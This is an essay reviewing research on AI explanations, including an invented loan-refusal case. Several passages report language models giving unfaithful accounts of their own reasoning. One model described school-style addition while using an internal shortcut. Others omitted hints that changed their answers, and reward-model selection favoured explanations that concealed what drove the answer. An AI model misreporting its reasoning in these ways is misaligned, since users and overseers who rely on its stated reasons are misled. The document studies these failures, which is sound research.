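A rule is more general than either kind of counterfactual because it states a condition that can apply to many cases. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared explanation styles for systems that predict how a business process will turn out. People found rules the most satisfying and the easiest to understand, but counterfactual explanations improved their performance on the task more.

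### When satisfaction and understanding separate

In a review, Domnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Van der Waa and colleagues in which counterfactual explanations increased people's satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve their predictions of the system. In another experiment, by Wang and Yin, counterfactual explanations helped people predict an AI system's decisions but did not reliably increase their confidence or trust in it. A satisfaction rating is therefore a poor substitute for a test of understanding, because it can overstate or understate how well people understand the system.

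One reason may be that people notice the effort an explanation takes more easily than what they learn from it. To follow a counterfactual explanation, people have to compare a real case with an imagined one, which takes effort but also gives them practice in seeing which changes affect the result. In the experiments by Narayanan and colleagues, people were less satisfied with the explanations that took them longer, although they answered almost as accurately.

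A third outcome is whether people accept a system's advice, and this does not always go with satisfaction either. Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025), in *Less or More*, tested explanations short enough for a smartwatch. A language model recommended an action based on what the user seemed to be doing, and explained the recommendation either in full sentences or with four brief labels naming the user's activity, location and goal, and the object they were using. The 44 participants acted faster and with less mental effort when they had the labels. When the labels were always on the screen, participants also accepted more recommendations, but they found the labels less satisfying than full sentences, which gave more detail and sounded more natural.

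Users accepted more recommendations with the labels but were more satisfied with the sentences, so a designer's choice between them would have depended on which measure the designer used. Neither measure shows whether people accepted the right recommendations. To test that, researchers need to include cases in which the system is wrong and see whether people reject its advice.

### Explanations from language models and misplaced confidence

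In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made predictions from census or student data with help from an AI system, and some received explanations written by a language model. The explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, but did not meaningfully change their overall accuracy.

The experiment also tested whether people knew when they were right, by checking whether their accuracy rose with their confidence. This relationship was clearer for the census data than for the student data, but the type of explanation made no clear difference. The language model's explanations therefore led people to follow the AI without making them better at judging their own answers.

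More information can also make people more confident in wrong answers. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), judges received different amounts of material, from a baseline to a full explanation in a language model's words. Their average confidence in wrong answers rose from 3.46 at the baseline to 3.90 with the full explanation. But at the baseline, judges were more often wrong when they were more confident. The full explanation was the only condition in which greater confidence went with greater accuracy, though only very slightly.

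These results are compatible, because the full explanation could have raised confidence in correct answers even more than in wrong ones. The judges would then have been slightly better at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones, while also being surer of the wrong ones. Someone who checks only the answers they feel unsure about would let more mistakes through. The analysis estimates a separate effect for each judge, which suits a small fixed panel better than a sample of the public. These figures are therefore not a good guide to how much ordinary users' confidence would rise.

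Neither 2026 study establishes that length itself causes misplaced confidence, because longer explanations usually contain more information, and persuasive ones may differ from neutral ones in tone as well as length. A direct test would give everyone the same AI answer and reasons, but lengthen some explanations only by restating those reasons. If people who read the longer explanations were more confident in wrong answers, the added words would be responsible.

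## Applying the evidence to an explanation of one AI decision

A lender could respond to people's preferences between explanations in three ways. It could send applicants whichever explanation people rate highest. It could rule out explanations that people find unacceptable and choose among the rest on other grounds. Or it could ignore the preferences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give some support to the last option, since they do not count satisfaction as a virtue. The choice matters more when a language model writes the explanation, because the model can produce a convincing reason whether or not that reason affected the decision.

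### Convincing accounts of the wrong reasons

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit-scoring system that predicts loan defaults and calculated feature attributions for its predictions. They then had a small language model describe the four most important factors in prose. In a case they audited, the language model wrote that three factors had raised the applicant's risk, although its instructions showed that they had lowered it.

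One case from a small model doesn't show how common the mistake is, but *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found it across several models and datasets, though more expensive models generally did better. In 86% of the cases where a language model got the direction of a factor's effect wrong, it presented a factor that helped the person as a reason for an unfavourable decision. For example, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour in a German credit dataset, but it sounded like a problem.

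When a language model makes the decision, it can write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that this text does not explain the answer without further checks. It is faithful only if the answer depends on its steps and it omits no critical factor. They cite an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model's internal activity included a shortcut for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method taught in school, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one, and did not mention the shortcut.

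Researchers measure how often models leave out what influenced them by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer. They select the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% (Chen et al., 2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models on 498 questions and found rates from about 40% to 90%. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, which are all that many users read.

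Some of these omissions may be less serious than they look. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) had models write out their reasoning many times. For one model and one kind of hint, the rate of faithful explanations approached 90% with 16 attempts, which suggests that many of the single accounts were incomplete rather than false. For two other kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference. But an applicant who receives only one explanation still doesn't get the missing reason.

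Readers may also be unable to tell which of the stated reasons affected the decision. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model's solution to a geometry problem from successive steps to measure how each step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. The model checked its work in almost the same words in two of the steps, but one had no effect on that chance and the other raised it from about 52% to 94%.

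### Whether explanations help people predict the system

There is also evidence in favour of models' explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

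If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for instance, the gain is 9 of the 30 percentage points still available, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' explanations of their own answers helped slightly more than other models' explanations of the same answers, so they contained more than a plausible guess.

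However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong conclusion. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

The predictors in that study were AI models, and people may benefit less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions with and without its explanations. With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some people gave up a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer.

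A more reliable check is to change the case and see whether the output changes. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code produces in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had probably caused it. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not help an AI predictor predict the effects of such changes. A lender can run a similar test on its own system.

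### When preference is the target

AI companies often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a human judge. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested how this training affects explanations. They asked a language model to complete sentences about people in various jobs with a male or female pronoun, and told it not to rely on stereotypes.

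When a reward model picked the best of 16 answers, the share of stereotypical answers rose from 57% to 72%. Replacing the job with a neutral word changed that share by 21 percentage points, compared with 8 before, so the job had more influence on the chosen answers. But the share of explanations that mentioned the job rose only from 23% to 30%. The reward model scored only the text, so it could not penalise an explanation for omitting the real reason. Misleading explanations became less common when the researchers also gave the reward model evidence of whether the job had affected the answer.

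A lender that selects explanations by applicants' ratings has the same problem, because applicants also see only the text.

### Whether language models find the simplest explanation

A lender might hope that a language model will leave out needless reasons. Sun and Saparov (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* using invented worlds of categories and properties. They hid some facts about each world and asked models for hypotheses to explain a set of observations. A model succeeded if its hypotheses explained every observation. A stricter standard required it to find exactly the hidden facts, which formed the simplest explanation.

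They also scored how economical each valid answer was:

quality = average uses per proposed hypothesis / average uses per hypothesis in the simplest set

A "use" is one appearance of a hypothesis in the reasoning that leads to an observation. In their example, three hypotheses are enough, including "all rodents are mammals", and each has three uses. Another answer replaces that hypothesis with separate ones about rats and squirrels, and adds an unnecessary one about cats. Its five hypotheses have ten uses in total, so its quality is (10/5)/(9/3), or 0.67.

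Models usually found the simplest explanation when the world was small and only one fact was missing. In more complex worlds with several missing facts, they often explained every observation without finding the simplest set of hypotheses. Sometimes they repeated an observation as a hypothesis. Stronger models such as GPT-5.4 did better, but the gap remained.

The score is higher when there are fewer hypotheses and when each one explains more. The results don't show that simpler explanations are more likely to be true, because the researchers built the worlds so that the simplest answer was correct. They do give lenders grounds to check a model's list of reasons for duplicates.

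### A refused loan

The following case and all its numbers are invented. Dana applies for a loan. The lender's system gives her 1.3 points for her strengths, such as a steady income, and approves any total of zero or more. It then subtracts 0.9 for her debts, 0.7 for a missed payment, 0.4 for a short credit history and 0.3 for nine small factors together:

1.3 − (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.3) = −1.0

Her debts account for 39% of the 2.3 points against her, and the three largest factors account for 87%. The lender is considering three explanations. One cites only her debts, another cites the three largest factors, and the longest lists all twelve with their points.

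| Question | One factor | Three factors | Twelve factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it faithful? | True, but not enough to explain the refusal | Yes | Yes |
| Do the listed factors share one underlying cause? | Only one factor listed | Unknown | Some do |
| Does it say what was left out? | No | Only if the lender adds a note | It omits her 1.3 points |
| Over what range of applicants does it hold? | Fails for many with the same debts | Holds whatever the small factors are | Only for people like Dana in all twelve respects |
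| Can she predict the result of a changed application? | No | Yes, with one more sentence | Yes, if she also knows about the 1.3 points |

The first row uses two tests discussed in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). Comprehensiveness measures how far support for the decision falls when the cited factors are removed, and sufficiency measures how much support remains when only those factors are kept. The one-factor explanation, which cites only Dana's debts, does badly on both tests. Without her debts, she would still have scored −0.1 and the lender would have refused her. With debts as her only problem, she would have scored 0.4 and got the loan. The three-factor explanation does well on both tests, because she would have scored 1.0 without the three largest factors and −0.7 with only those three against her.

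An explanation citing only Dana's debts and the missed payment would also do well, but she wouldn't learn from it that a longer credit history could help.

The question about a common cause checks root simplicity. The lender can look for shared causes only in its own data. People might prefer a story in which Dana lost her job, borrowed money to get by and then missed a payment, because it leaves fewer causes unexplained, but the system has no record of a lost job, and in this case the missed payment is a bank's mistake. Suppose three of the small factors, worth 0.1 points together, also measure how long Dana has had credit. If the lender groups them with her short credit history, the three-factor explanation covers 91% of the points against her without getting longer.

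As for range, suppose the nine small factors together never move anyone's total by more than 0.3 points either way. Anyone with Dana's strengths and her three main problems will then score between −1.0 and −0.4, so the lender will refuse them all. Someone with the same strengths and debts but neither of the other two problems will score at least 0.1 and get the loan.

The last question matters most if Dana wants to apply again.

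| Change to the application | New total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the debts | −0.1 | Refused |
| Correct the missed payment | −0.3 | Refused |
| Have a longer credit history | −0.6 | Refused |
| Clear the debts and correct the missed payment | 0.6 | Approved |
| Clear the debts and have a longer credit history | 0.3 | Approved |
| Correct the missed payment and have a longer credit history | 0.1 | Approved |

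Dana therefore cannot get the loan by changing only the factor with the largest share of the blame. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) compares each factor's rank in an attribution with the proportion of people refused credit who could get approved by changing that factor alone.

### The most satisfying version fails

Suppose applicants rate the one-factor explanation 5.8 out of 7, the three-factor one 5.2 and the twelve-factor one 3.1. The one-factor explanation might do well because it makes the remedy obvious, and Domnich and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with advice that seemed feasible. Real ratings could differ, since people in several studies preferred fuller explanations.

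If the lender chooses the explanation people prefer, it tells Dana only that her debts are too high. She sells her car, clears her debts and applies again a month later. She scores −0.1, and the lender refuses her again. The explanation gave her no reason to look at the missed payment, so the bank's mistake is still on her record. If she had known about the mistake, she could have kept the car, corrected the record and waited for her credit history to lengthen.

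If the lender ignores what people prefer, it sends Dana all twelve factors. She could work out every result in the second table from that list and her 1.3 points, but she might stop reading before she does.

If preference is a limit, the lender might reject any explanation that rates below 4 and choose the remaining one that does best on the five questions. It would then send the three-factor version, with two additions:

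> We refused your application mainly because of your debts, a missed payment and your short credit history. Nine smaller factors made up 13% of the points against you. Changing any two of the three main factors would have led to approval, but changing only one would not.

### Objections to putting faithfulness first

Even a faithful explanation doesn't help if nobody reads it. That is a good reason to set a minimum standard of readability and put the full list behind a link, but it does not justify leaving out the missed payment. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) accept that a faithful explanation can be too technical to use, but they also argue that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Dana would have been better off ignoring the short explanation than selling her car because of it. Instead of using ratings, a lender could set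 the readability standard by asking readers what would happen if they cleared their debts.

Another difficulty is that the minimum rating is arbitrary. If the lender had set it at 5.5 instead of 4, only the one-factor explanation would have met it, and the minimum would have had the same effect as a target. To prevent this, the lender must apply the faithfulness tests first. If no faithful explanation reaches the minimum, the lender should rewrite one until it does, or lower the minimum.

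A more technical objection is that a factor's share of responsibility for a decision depends on how one calculates it. Pratama and Tseng compared two popular methods, SHAP and LIME. About eight of the ten most important factors were the same under both methods, but their order was not reliably the same.

Suppose Dana's system instead subtracts 0.6 for high debts, 0.4 for a missed payment and a further 0.6 for having both. Adding her debts to an otherwise clean record would lower her total by 0.6, but removing them from her actual application would raise it by 1.2. SHAP averages over the possible orders of adding the factors, so it assigns (0.6 + 1.2)/2, or 0.9, to her debts and 0.7 to the missed payment. These are the same shares as before, but clearing her debts would now raise her total from −1.0 to 0.2 and get her the loan. Two systems can therefore produce identical attributions but treat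 the same changed application differently.

Percentages such as 39% and 87% are thus a weak basis for advice. The lender can instead run each changed application through the system and report the results, which don't depend on the attribution method. It still has to choose which changes to try.

Tests of faithfulness can also give conflicting results. If a system refuses anyone who has either high debts or a missed payment, and an applicant has both, her debts are sufficient for the refusal, but removing them would not change the decision. Shanklin and colleagues show that common measures can rank two explanations of the same decision in opposite orders. The purpose of an explanation can justify choosing one measure over another, so they do not conclude that the choice is arbitrary. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs to know that clearing her debts would not be enough. If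 she suspects that the missed payment is a mistake, she needs to know that it would have led to a refusal even without her debts.
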